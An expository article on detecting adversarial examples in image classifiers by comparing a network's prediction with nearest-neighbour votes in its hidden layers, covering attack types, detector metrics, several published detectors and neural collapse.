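# Detecting adversarial examples by comparing a network's output with nearest-neighbour votes in its hidden layers

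## Background: hidden layers, adversarial examples and nearest neighbours

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a neural network misclassify it. One way to detect such inputs uses the network's hidden layers, each of which turns the input into a list of numbers. A detector can find the training examples whose lists are closest to the input's and check whether their labels match the class the network predicts. If the network's output is "ostrich" and the closest training images are nearly all school buses, the output is suspect. Researchers developed the main versions of this method between 2017 and 2021, mostly on image classifiers.

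### Layers, class scores and softmax

A neural network classifier computes its answer in stages. The first layer, $f_1$, takes the input $x$ (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and produces a new list of numbers. The second layer takes that list and produces another, and so on up to the last layer, $f_L$, which produces one score per class:

$$z = f_L(f_{L-1}(\dots f_2(f_1(x)) \dots))$$

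A typical hidden layer multiplies its incoming list by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry and replaces negative results with zero (the ReLU operation). The resulting list is the input's representation at that layer. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) write that in a network that recognises objects, early representations usually capture shapes and colours, later ones capture parts of objects, and the last stage gives the class. The last hidden layer is the embedding layer, and $f_L$ computes the class scores from its representation.

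The scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for the $K$ classes, also known as logits, can take any size and sign. The softmax function makes them positive and makes them sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The resulting list is the softmax output, and the predicted class is the one with the largest entry. Suppose a network has three classes, cat, dog and truck, and gives an image the scores 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the softmax output is 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the predicted class is cat.

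The softmax formula gives reason to doubt the common reading of that largest entry as the probability that the prediction is right. Multiplying the three scores by five, to 10, 5 and 0, raises the entry for "cat" from 0.67 to 0.993 without changing the ranking of the classes. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out more generally that rescaling the scores can bring the largest softmax value as near to 1 as one likes without changing the classifier's decision on any input. Adding 100 to each score changes nothing, because the softmax output depends only on the gaps between the scores. The output also has no entry for "none of these".

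A network's softmax values can still be informative if they match its accuracy. A network is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of its predictions with a softmax value of 0.8 are correct. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, had an average confidence well above its accuracy, while the two nearly matched for an older 5-layer network. They attribute this partly to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, which for a single example is $-\log p_c$, where $c$ is the correct class. Once a network classifies almost every training example correctly, training can lower the loss further only by raising the softmax values.

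Newer image models tend to be underconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested three recent architectures on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that their softmax values were too low for their accuracy. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), still describes overconfidence as the usual direction of error, so the direction seems to depend on the model. Hekler and colleagues also found that corrupted or unusual images generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in both old and new models, and that corrections fitted on ordinary images could make calibration worse when the corruption was severe.

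Even perfect calibration would not help much against an attacker, because calibration is an average over ordinary inputs and an attacker does not pick inputs at random. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that ReLU networks almost always give high softmax values on inputs far from their training data. That result does not directly cover adversarial examples, whose pixel values are close to those of ordinary images, but an older experiment does. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attacked a network that classified handwritten digits. The network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

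### Adversarial examples and the attacks that produce them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They made barely visible changes to photographs that AlexNet, an early image classifier, had labelled correctly, and AlexNet then labelled every one an ostrich. Random noise is far less effective. In their tests on handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) left the images hardly readable, but the network still classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

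A benign input is one that nobody has altered to mislead the network. Let $x$ be a benign input that the network classifies correctly as $c$, its original class. An altered version $x'$ is an adversarial example if the network gives it some other class, the attacked class, and the change is within a limit:

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

In a targeted attack the attacker chooses the attacked class in advance. In an untargeted one any wrong class will do.

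The double bars stand for a measure of size, and two measures are common in the literature. The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. They can rank the same changes in opposite order. On a 28-by-28 grey image, turning one pixel from black to white has size 1 under both norms, while shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 has an $\ell_\infty$ size of 0.1 but an $\ell_2$ size of 2.8. Limits under different norms are therefore not comparable. Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that neither norm matches human perception exactly. Some papers also count pixel values from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8 there is about 0.031 on the scale from 0 to 1.

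Later results refer to these attacks by name:

- L-BFGS, the attack of Szegedy and colleagues, named after an optimisation routine, aims at the smallest $\ell_2$ change that produces a chosen class.
- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, aims at speed: it raises the loss in a single step that uses up the whole $\ell_\infty$ limit.
- DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, aims at the smallest change that alters the predicted class, whatever the new class may be.
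- BIM, the basic iterative method of Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, and PGD, the projected gradient descent of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, take many small steps and aim at the highest loss available within the limit.
- The Carlini–Wagner attack aims at the smallest change that produces a chosen class, with a setting for how far that class's score must lead the others.
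- AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, runs four different attacks in combination and aims at a dependable minimum test that needs no tuning.

An attack's aim affects how much weight a result against it deserves. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), FGSM underestimates how vulnerable a network is in the worst case. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as still the standard benchmark attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, reports accuracy under AutoAttack, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). An attack that seeks the smallest change can stop once the input is just inside the wrong class, whereas PGD keeps raising the loss for as long as its number of steps and its limit on the size of the change allow.

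### Detectors and robust classifiers

A defence can try to classify attacked inputs correctly or just detect them. A robust classifier still gives the original class after any change within the limit. Mądry and colleagues pursued this goal by training networks on attacked images. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attacks. A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and flags inputs that look attacked, so that the system can reject them or pass them to a person. It doesn't have to work out the original class. In their 2017 paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner described the turn to detectors as a response to the difficulty of classifying attacked inputs correctly. The neighbour methods are mainly detectors, although a neighbour vote can also be used to classify an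 input.

### Nearest-neighbour classification

The k-nearest-neighbour rule classifies an input using a reference set of labelled examples, a distance and a whole number $k$. It finds the $k$ reference examples closest to the input and returns the most common label among them. If $k = 5$ and the neighbours' labels are cat, cat, dog, cat and truck, the rule returns "cat", with three votes of five. The detectors apply the rule to representations instead of pixels, usually with the training data as the reference set. They measure how much of the vote goes to the class the network has already predicted, using the agreement score defined in the next section.

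With $k = 1$, a single mislabelled or odd reference example can decide the outcome. A large $k$ reduces this risk but includes more distant examples that have little to do with the input. Once $k$ exceeds the number of reference examples in a class, no vote for that class can be unanimous. In their 2018 ImageNet experiments, Carrara, Falchi and colleagues set $k$ to 1,000, roughly the number of training images per class (*Adversarial image detection in deep neural networks*).

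Their distance was Euclidean, the $\ell_2$ norm of the difference between two representations $a$ and $b$. The common alternative is cosine distance, which compares directions and ignores length:

$$d_{\text{cos}}(a, b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert_2 \, \lVert b \rVert_2}$$

Euclidean and cosine distance can pick different neighbours. For example, the point (1, 1) is nearer to (1, 0) than to (3, 3) by Euclidean distance (1 versus 2.83). By cosine distance it is nearer to (3, 3) (0 versus 0.29), because both points lie in the same direction from the origin. Rescaling every representation to length 1 first makes both distances rank the neighbours identically.

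### How to measure a detector

A detector gives each input a suspicion score and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.4, three attacked inputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three benign inputs score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | Share of attacked inputs that the detector flags | 2 of 3 |
| False positive rate | Share of benign inputs that the detector flags | 1 of 3 |
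| AUC | Chance that a random attacked input scores as more suspicious than a random benign one | 8 of 9 pairs, or 89% |
| Equal error rate accuracy | Detection accuracy at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally frequent | 67% |
| F1 | Twice the correct flags, divided by twice the correct flags plus false alarms plus misses | 0.67 |

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. AUC is the area under that curve, and guessing gives an AUC of 50%. In the example, the same six scores give an AUC of 89% and an equal error rate accuracy of 67%, so one paper's AUC can't be compared directly with another paper's accuracy.

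F1 also depends on how common attacks are in the test set. A detector that catches 85% of attacks and wrongly flags 15% of benign inputs has an F1 of 0.85 on a test set split evenly between the two. On a test set with 100 attacked inputs and 10,000 benign ones, the same detector raises 1,500 false alarms and 85 correct flags, so its F1 falls to 0.10, while the other measures in the table do not change.

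Some papers also reverse the labels. For Carrara and colleagues, "positive means non-adversarial", so their true positive rate is the share of benign inputs that the detector accepts, and their false positives are attacks that it accepts. AUC and accuracy at the equal error rate are the same under either convention, but F1 can change. The detector that scored 0.10 above scores 0.92 when benign inputs are the positives. Here, attacked inputs are the positives unless the text states otherwise.

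### What the attacker knows

All these figures also depend on whether the attack used to make the test inputs took the detector into account. A detector-blind attack targets only the classifier. A detector-aware attack uses knowledge of the detector, typically by searching for a change that produces a wrong class and keeps the suspicion score low. The standard attacks listed above are detector-blind when run unmodified, including AutoAttack, despite its strength against classifiers.

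Carlini and Wagner divide the detector-aware case in two. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters and can optimise against it directly. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training method, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute on similar data, attacks it, and relies on transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one network to fool another. Carlini and Wagner treat the detector-blind test as the easiest of the three, which any detector should pass. A detector that fails it will also fail the other two.

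## Scoring the predicted class by its neighbours' votes

The simplest agreement score is the share of the neighbour vote that goes to the predicted class. In *Detecting adversarial example attacks to deep neural networks* (2017), Carrara, Falchi and colleagues built a detector on this score, and their 2018 paper extended the tests to more layers and a second network. The detector needs only the trained network and its training images, without retraining, a second model or training on adversarial examples.

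### The detector step by step

For each input $x$, the detector works as follows:

1. The network classifies $x$ and predicts a class $c$.
2. The detector takes the representation that one chosen hidden layer produced during that classification.
3. It retrieves the $k$ training images whose representations are closest to it in Euclidean distance, and ranks them from nearest to farthest.
4. It computes the agreement score of $c$ from their labels.
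5. It rejects the input if the score is below a threshold, and otherwise accepts the network's prediction.

The score is

$$s(x, c) = \frac{\sum_{i\,:\,c_i = c} w_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

where $c_i$ is the label of the $i$-th nearest training image and $w_i$ is its weight. The numerator adds up the weights of the neighbours labelled $c$, and the denominator adds up all the weights, so the score lies between 0 and 1. Carrara and colleagues tried three weightings:

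- Equal weights, $w_i = 1$, make the score a plain share of the votes.
- Rank weights, $w_i = 1/i$, give the second neighbour half the weight of the first, the third a third, and so on.
- Distance weights, $w_i = 1/d_i^2$, where $d_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th neighbour, give a neighbour at twice the distance a quarter of the weight.

Suppose $k = 10$ and the predicted class holds ranks 4 and 9. With equal weights, the score is 2/10 = 0.20. With rank weights, the two votes contribute 1/4 + 1/9 = 0.361 out of a total of 2.929, so the score is about 0.12. With distance weights, if the three nearest neighbours are at distance 1 and the other seven at distance 2, the two votes contribute 0.5 out of a total of 4.75, so the score is about 0.11. If all ten are equally far away, the distance-weighted score is 0.20, the same as with equal weights.

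Rank weights heavily favour the nearest images even when $k$ is large. With $k = 1{,}000$, the single nearest neighbour carries 13% of the total weight, more than the farthest 500 together (9%). A class whose only vote comes from the nearest neighbour scores 0.13 under rank weights and 0.001 under equal weights, so one mislabelled training image can matter much more under rank weights.

### Why a low score can be normal

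The detector uses the predicted class's score in the neighbour vote, regardless of which class wins. Carrara and colleagues considered it unlikely that a correctly predicted class would have the highest score of all the classes, so they did not flag every input for which the winner differed from the network's prediction. They did consider it implausible that a correct prediction would have a very low score.

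The number of classes explains much of this. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so neighbours drawn at random from equally large classes would give each class about 0.1% of the votes. Suppose a photograph of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog has 1,000 neighbours, of which 110 show that breed, 150 show Bernese mountain dogs and the rest belong to dozens of other classes. The correct class scores only 0.11 and gets fewer votes than the Bernese mountain dog, but its share is 110 times what it would get by chance. In a problem with two classes, 0.11 would be strong evidence against the prediction.

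A large $k$ also lowers scores. If a class has 1,000 training images and $k$ is 1,000, an equal-weight score of 1 would require every image of that class to be nearer to the input than any image of another class. A small $k$ makes scores coarse. With equal weights, scores move in steps of 0.1 for ten neighbours, which is too coarse to separate low but normal scores from suspicious ones, and in steps of 0.001 for 1,000 neighbours. A suitable threshold therefore depends on the number of classes, the layer, the weighting and $k$, and a threshold from one system has no meaning in another.

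### The test on OverFeat

The main experiment used the fast version of OverFeat, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. For benign inputs, Carrara and colleagues took one correctly classified validation image from each of the 1,000 classes. They attacked each image with both L-BFGS and FGSM, aiming each attack at a randomly chosen class. L-BFGS failed to change the prediction for eight images, which left 992 L-BFGS examples and 1,000 FGSM examples. The reference set was the ImageNet training set, and $k$ was 1,000.

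They compared three of OverFeat's hidden layers. The earliest, pool5, produces 1,024 small grids of numbers, and they averaged each grid to get a representation of 1,024 numbers. The next two, fc6 and fc7, each produce 4,096 numbers, and fc7 is the embedding layer.

They also tested rescaling each representation to length 1 before measuring distances, or applying principal component analysis (PCA) followed by whitening. PCA finds the directions in which the representations vary most, and they kept the top 256. Whitening then divides the value along each direction by its standard deviation. Without whitening, a direction with ten times the standard deviation of another contributes on average a hundred times as much to the squared distance, so a few directions can determine which images count as neighbours.

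The table gives the equal error rate accuracy for the distance-weighted score, in per cent.

| Layer | Processing | L-BFGS | FGSM | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool5 | None | 71.0 | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| pool5 | Length 1 | 81.7 | 76.6 | 79.1 |
| pool5 | PCA and whitening | 86.5 | 83.5 | 85.0 |
| fc6 | None | 76.3 | 88.6 | 82.0 |
| fc6 | Length 1 | 69.4 | 84.7 | 76.3 |
| fc6 | PCA and whitening | 67.9 | 84.4 | 75.3 |
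| fc7 | None | 76.7 | 87.8 | 81.9 |
| fc7 | Length 1 | 64.7 | 86.1 | 73.9 |
| fc7 | PCA and whitening | 63.6 | 85.9 | 73.1 |

The best accuracy, 85.0%, means the detector wrongly rejected about 15% of the benign images and missed about 15% of the attacked ones. Processing the features mattered far more than weighting the votes. On pool5, PCA and whitening raised the accuracy by almost 15 points, while equal weights (84.9%) and rank weights (84.8%) did practically as well as distance weights.

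The same processing worsened the results on fc6 and fc7. Carrara and colleagues suggest that dropout is the reason, since OverFeat used it in these two layers but not in pool5. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, which tends to make the units less redundant, so PCA would have little redundancy to remove. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by training the network without dropout.

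Unprocessed fc6 representations did better than pool5 against FGSM, at 88.6%, but much worse against L-BFGS, at 76.3%. Carrara and colleagues attribute the gap to the smaller changes that L-BFGS makes. Since a defender doesn't know which attack to expect, pool5's more even results are probably more useful than fc6's higher score against FGSM.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. The best result was selected from 27 combinations of three layers, three kinds of processing and three weightings, using the same images on which it is reported. The equal error rate threshold also comes from the test images, including the attacked ones, which a defender would not have in advance. Neither effect is likely to explain the 15-point gap between raw and processed pool5 representations. On InceptionV3, a newer network, the best result was lower, at 79.2%.

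A defender who doesn't want to reject 15% of benign inputs can lower the threshold. With pool5, PCA, whitening and distance weights, a threshold of about 0.002 kept more than 98% of the correctly classified benign images and caught more than half of the L-BFGS examples and more than 40% of the FGSM examples. With equal weights, a score of 0.002 would mean two votes in a thousand. A low threshold works because scores below about 0.003 are rare among benign images but common among attacked ones. According to Carrara and colleagues, the detector can also catch about 80% of the attacked images while keeping more than 90% of the correctly classified benign ones.

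In the earlier mix of 10,000 benign inputs and 100 attacked ones, with the attacks split evenly between the two methods, the low threshold would catch at least 45 attacks and raise up to 200 false alarms. The setting that catches about 80 attacks could raise up to 1,000. Carrara and colleagues propose a use that false alarms would affect less, in which the operator of an online classifier averages the scores of all images from each source and blocks any source with an unusually low average. They did not test this idea, which would work only against an attacker who sends many attacked images from the same account or address.

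### Failures on classes that look alike

For most of the highest-scoring attacked images, the attacked class resembled the original. A basenji, a small reddish dog, scored 0.13 as an Arctic fox. A chime scored 0.13 as a barometer, a Greater Swiss Mountain dog 0.11 as a Bernese mountain dog, and a jeep 0.11 as a pickup truck. The lowest-scoring pairs had little in common. A revolver classified as a mousetrap and an assault rifle classified as a Border terrier both scored 0.00. But resemblance does not obviously explain why one Weimaraner, a grey hunting dog, scored 0.10 as a lorikeet, a parrot.

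Failures of this kind follow from the definition of the score. An unaltered photograph of a jeep already has many pickup trucks among its neighbours, so its agreement score for "pickup truck" is high. An attack that changed the network's output to "pickup truck" without changing the hidden representation would therefore pass the detector. An attack needs to change the representation only if the original image has few neighbours from the target class.

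The random choice of attacked classes therefore made the test easier. Two classes drawn at random from 1,000 seldom look alike, but an attacker can choose a similar class, and an untargeted attack may reach one because it is nearby. How much this matters depends on the attacker's aim. Confusing two breeds of mountain dog does little harm. Someone who wants to get a picture of a weapon past a content filter needs a harmless class, and harmless classes tend to look different from weapons. Carrara and colleagues chose their examples of successful detection from images that such a filter might block.

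All the attacks in this experiment were detector-blind. In an article for the research magazine *ERCIM News*, Carrara, Falchi and colleagues left detector-aware attacks to later work. They described the wider goal as a confidence score for a prediction that people can trace back to the training data. If the network predicts "mousetrap" but the nearest training images show revolvers, a person can look at those images and see why the score is low.

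### Comparing the whole vote with the softmax output

The vote share discards part of the neighbour vote. If the predicted class holds two votes of ten, the equal-weight score is 0.20 whether the other eight votes go to a single rival or to eight different classes. A natural alternative compares all the votes with the whole softmax output. Let $h_j$ be the share of the $k$ votes that goes to class $j$, and $p_j$ the softmax value of that class. A common form of the chi-square distance between the two lists is

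$$\chi^2(p, h) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_j \frac{(p_j - h_j)^2}{p_j + h_j}$$

It is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they have no class in common.

In the earlier example, the softmax output was 0.67 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.09 for truck. If ten neighbours vote six for cat, three for dog and one for truck, the distance is below 0.01. If they vote six for cat, none for dog and four for truck, it is about 0.22. The vote share for cat is 0.60 in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

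This extra sensitivity has a drawback, because the distance also depends on how confident the network is. If the class scores are five times as large, the softmax value for "cat" is 0.993, and the distance to the harmless vote of six, three and one rises from below 0.01 to about 0.24, slightly more than the suspicious vote produced. A detector based on this distance would therefore flag benign inputs if the network were overconfident. The vote share avoids this problem because it uses the softmax output only to find the largest entry.

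In *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) measured a chi-square distance between softmax outputs and neighbour votes on benign CIFAR-10 images, finding neighbours in the network's 256-dimensional embedding layer. The median distance was 0.143, which they describe as very close. It was this small partly because they tried values of $k$ between 10 and 300 for each image and kept the one that gave the smallest distance. A detector with a fixed $k$ would produce larger distances on benign inputs. Drory and colleagues were studying the effect of wrong training labels and did not test the distance on attacked images.

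Tested detectors have used close relatives of this distance, though apparently not the distance itself. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, compare the neighbour vote with the vote that is normal for the predicted class, and leave the softmax values out. They first collect benign inputs that the network assigned to class $c$ and estimate $\pi_j$, the average share of votes that class $j$ gets among their neighbours. For a new input with the same prediction and $k_j$ votes for class $j$, they compute

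$$T = \sum_j k_j \log \frac{k_j}{k\,\pi_j} = k \sum_j h_j \log \frac{h_j}{\pi_j}$$

The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the observed shares from the expected ones. It is zero if the two match and grows as more votes go to classes that rarely receive them.

Suppose that inputs predicted as "cat" normally get 80% cat votes, 15% dog votes and 5% truck votes. With ten neighbours, eight cat votes and two dog votes give $T = 0.6$. Two cat votes and eight dog votes give 10.6, while two cat votes and eight truck votes give 19.4. The cat vote share is 0.20 in both of these last cases, but $T$ is much higher with the truck votes because inputs predicted as "cat" seldom get them. The method also works for classes whose normal vote share is low, since it compares each input with others that received the same prediction.

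Raghuram and colleagues repeat the comparison for every class that could be the original one. Their final score is high if the votes are unusual for the predicted class and typical of some other class, as they expect for an attacked image. Like Papernot and McDaniel, they turn the results from several layers into p-values, which measure how rare a result is among benign inputs. In tests on small images of objects and digits, their detector outperformed the five others it was compared with in almost all cases. These tests evaluated the whole system, so they do not show how much of the gain came from the divergence.

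Raghuram and colleagues also describe a 2019 detector by Miller, Wang and Kesidis that does use the whole softmax output. It measures the KL divergence between that output and class probabilities estimated from a hidden layer. The estimates come from a Gaussian mixture (a sum of bell-shaped distributions) fitted to each class's representations, not from neighbours' votes. Raghuram and colleagues doubt that Gaussian mixtures suit representations with thousands of entries.

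A more recent detector, *KoALA* (Li and Shoukry, 2025), drops the neighbours as well. It stores one centroid per class, the average of that class's representations in the embedding layer, and scales every representation so that its entries are positive and sum to one. It then classifies each input by its closest centroid under two distance measures. One is KL divergence, which responds to small changes spread over many entries. The other counts the entries that differ by more than a set fraction of the average difference, so it responds to large changes in a few entries. The detector flags the input if the two classifications disagree. The idea is that an attacker with a limited budget can spread the change thinly or concentrate it, but will find it hard to fool both measures at once.

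Carrara and colleagues avoided comparing the two winning classes because doing so can raise many false alarms on benign inputs. Li and Shoukry do compare them, but reduce that risk by fine-tuning the network on benign images until both classifications are usually correct. On CIFAR-10, their detector caught 97% of attacked images, and 96% of the images it flagged were attacked. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it caught 94%, but only 71% of the images it flagged were attacked.

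Li and Shoukry also prove that no attack can fool both classifications if the two agree on the benign original, the centroids of the two classes differ enough in at least one entry, and the attack changes no entry of the hidden representation by more than 3/16 of its value. Attacks are usually limited by how much they change the pixels, and a small change in pixels can become a large change by the embedding layer, so the proof does not cover every attack that stays within a pixel limit.

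### The trust score

The trust score of Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, replaces votes with a ratio of distances:

$$\xi(x) = \frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest other class}}{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the predicted class}}$$

The distance to a class is the distance to its nearest training example, in pixels or in any hidden layer. A trust score above 1 means the predicted class is the closest, and a score below 1 means another class is closer. In the earlier example with ten neighbours, the nearest example of the predicted class was at rank 4. If the first neighbour is at distance 1.0 and the fourth at 1.1, the trust score is 0.91. If the fourth is at distance 3 instead, the trust score is 0.33. The rank-weighted vote share is 0.12 in both cases.

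The distance to each class depends on only one training example, so a single outlier can distort the score. Jiang and colleagues therefore filter each class first. They measure the distance from every training example to its tenth-nearest neighbour in the same class, then drop a chosen fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the largest distances. The remaining examples approximate the class's high-density region. They skipped this step on the larger image datasets to save computation.

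Their main theorem relates the trust score to the Bayes-optimal classifier, the one that always gives the most probable class for an input. The key assumption is a margin $\gamma$: if the distance from $x$ to the high-density region of class $i$ is less than $1 - \gamma$ times its distance to that of class $j$, then $i$ is the more probable class for $x$. Leaving out an error term that shrinks as the training set grows, the theorem has two parts:

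$$\xi(x) < 1 - \gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the prediction differs from the Bayes-optimal class}$$

$$\frac{1}{\xi(x)} < 1 - \gamma \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the prediction is the Bayes-optimal class}$$

Both parts follow from the margin. If the score is below $1 - \gamma$, some other class is closer than the predicted one by more than the margin, so that class is more probable. If the inverse is below $1 - \gamma$, the predicted class is closer than the nearest other class, and therefore than every other class, by more than the margin, so it is the most probable. With $\gamma = 0.2$, a score below 0.8 implies disagreement with the Bayes-optimal classifier and a score above 1.25 implies agreement. Scores from 0.8 to 1.25 imply neither.

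The theorem also assumes that the examples of each class lie mostly on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, and that the share of stray examples is smaller than $\alpha$. The density of examples must change neither too abruptly nor too slowly at the edge of the high-density region. Under these assumptions, the amount of data needed depends on the dimension $d$ of the surface rather than the number of pixels, but it can still be very large. One term in the error bound shrinks as $n^{-1/(2d)}$ for $n$ training examples, so with $d = 10$, halving that term takes about a million times as many examples. The bound is a worst case, and the actual error may shrink faster.

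Agreement with the Bayes-optimal classifier also does not guarantee a correct prediction. If two classes overlap, even the best possible classifier is sometimes wrong, and Jiang and colleagues point out that the theorem does not guarantee that the trust score will predict errors. Attacks can cause a further problem if distances are measured in a hidden layer. Suppose an attack on a photograph of a school bus moves its hidden representation among those of ostriches. Among benign images with such a representation, "ostrich" is probably the most common class. The trust score for "ostrich" would then be high and the theorem would hold, but the prediction would still be wrong.

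Jiang and colleagues tested the score on ordinary mistakes, not attacks. On five small, low-dimensional benchmark datasets, it identified correct and incorrect predictions better than the classifier's own confidence did. On MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10, the improvement was small or absent, and they call the result on CIFAR-100 essentially negative. The choice of layer made little difference. The trust score was also one of the five methods that Raghuram and colleagues tested on attacked images, and their divergence-based detector outperformed it in almost all cases.

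## Why output and neighbours usually agree on benign inputs

A neighbour-based detector is useful only if a benign input's neighbours usually match the network's prediction. If they often disagreed, no threshold could catch many attacks without also rejecting many benign inputs. In a deep network's embedding layer, the neighbours and the prediction almost always agree, at least on small image datasets. They agree so often that they probably also agree on many attacked inputs, and they certainly do on many of the network's ordinary mistakes.

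### Agreement rates

In *DNN or k-NN*, Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2018) compared trained networks with a k-nearest-neighbour classifier that used the network's embedding layer to find neighbours among the training images. For a Wide-ResNet image classifier and $k = 30$, the two predicted the same class for 99.98% of test images on MNIST, 99.71% on CIFAR-10 and 98.1% on CIFAR-100. A detector that flagged every disagreement would flag about 0.3% of benign images on CIFAR-10 and 1.9% on CIFAR-100.

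The number of neighbours, $k$, hardly affected the neighbour classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10. It stayed between 95.19% and 95.26% as $k$ went from 1 to 1,000, close to the network's 95.22%. On CIFAR-100, the neighbour classifier's accuracy dropped from 78.97% with 30 neighbours to 76.58% with 1,000, twice the number of training images in each class.

Agreement was weaker in simpler networks. A two-layer network differed from its neighbour classifier by about 4.5 percentage points in accuracy on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Agreement also depended on the layer. In the Wide-ResNet, the neighbour classifier became more accurate from layer to layer, and it matched the network's own accuracy at a later layer on CIFAR-100 than on MNIST. Carrara and colleagues got their best OverFeat results from two layers before the embedding layer, which helps explain why they did not expect a correctly predicted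 class to win the vote. Cohen and colleagues also scaled every embedding to length 1 inside the network, which tends to tighten the clusters and may have raised the agreement.

It is less clear whether the likeness depends on the network generalising. In the first version of their paper, Cohen and colleagues trained the Wide-ResNet on random labels, so that it could only guess on new images. They still found excellent agreement between the network and k-nearest neighbours on the test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about 85% agreement on those of CIFAR-100. In a revised version, they added two linear classifiers, support vector machines and logistic regression, made the comparison at several layers, and concluded that networks resemble k-nearest neighbours on new data only where they generalise. The disagreement between the versions matters little for detection, because a network that only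 guesses on new images would not need protection.

### Evidence from wrong labels

The output and the neighbours agree often partly because both are usually right. Two classifiers that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of inputs, however differently they work. Agreement on the network's mistakes is more informative. When the Wide-ResNet misclassified a CIFAR-10 image, the neighbours chose the same wrong class 96.5% of the time. For LeNet, an older and smaller network, the figure was about 80%.

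The match also extends beyond the winning class. Drory and colleagues report a median chi-square distance of 0.143 between the softmax output and the neighbour vote, but they do not give the formula. Under the form given earlier, a softmax output of 1 for a single class is that far from a vote in which the class holds 75%. A close match can therefore still include a fair number of neighbours from other classes.

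In their main experiments, they changed the training labels and observed the effect on the output. Suppose someone picks a share $\gamma$ of the training images at random and gives each a random label from $L$ classes. Around a typical test image, the correct label makes up about $1 - \gamma + \gamma/L$ of the neighbours' labels, and every other label about $\gamma/L$. With 30% noise and ten classes, these shares are 0.73 and 0.03. The softmax outputs of networks trained on such data had roughly this shape. When the mislabelled images in each class all got the same wrong label, the extra softmax weight on wrong labels went mostly to that one.

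Drory and colleagues changed 20% of MNIST training labels at random, and a network still reached nearly 100% accuracy on correctly labelled test images. When the same share of wrong labels was concentrated in groups of similar images, accuracy dropped to 80%. A neighbour vote would behave the same way, because wrong labels seldom outnumber correct ones in any neighbourhood unless they are concentrated. This is stronger evidence of a link between output and neighbours than a high agreement rate, because the experiment altered the labels and the output changed as a result. It also suggests that a detector using the mislabelled training images as its reference set would miss the network's errors in a mislabelled region, since the neighbours there would agree with the wrong answers.

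### Neural collapse

The geometry of the embedding layer offers an explanation. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a network already classifies practically all its training examples correctly. Across three types of network and seven image datasets, they observed four tendencies, which they call neural collapse:

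1. The embeddings of each class's training examples gather around their average, the class mean.
2. Measured from the average of all the embeddings, the class means become equally long and spread out at equal angles, as far apart as possible. With ten classes, the angle between any two is about 96 degrees.
3. The weights that compute a class's score align with that class's mean.
4. The network's decision becomes the same as choosing the class with the nearest mean.

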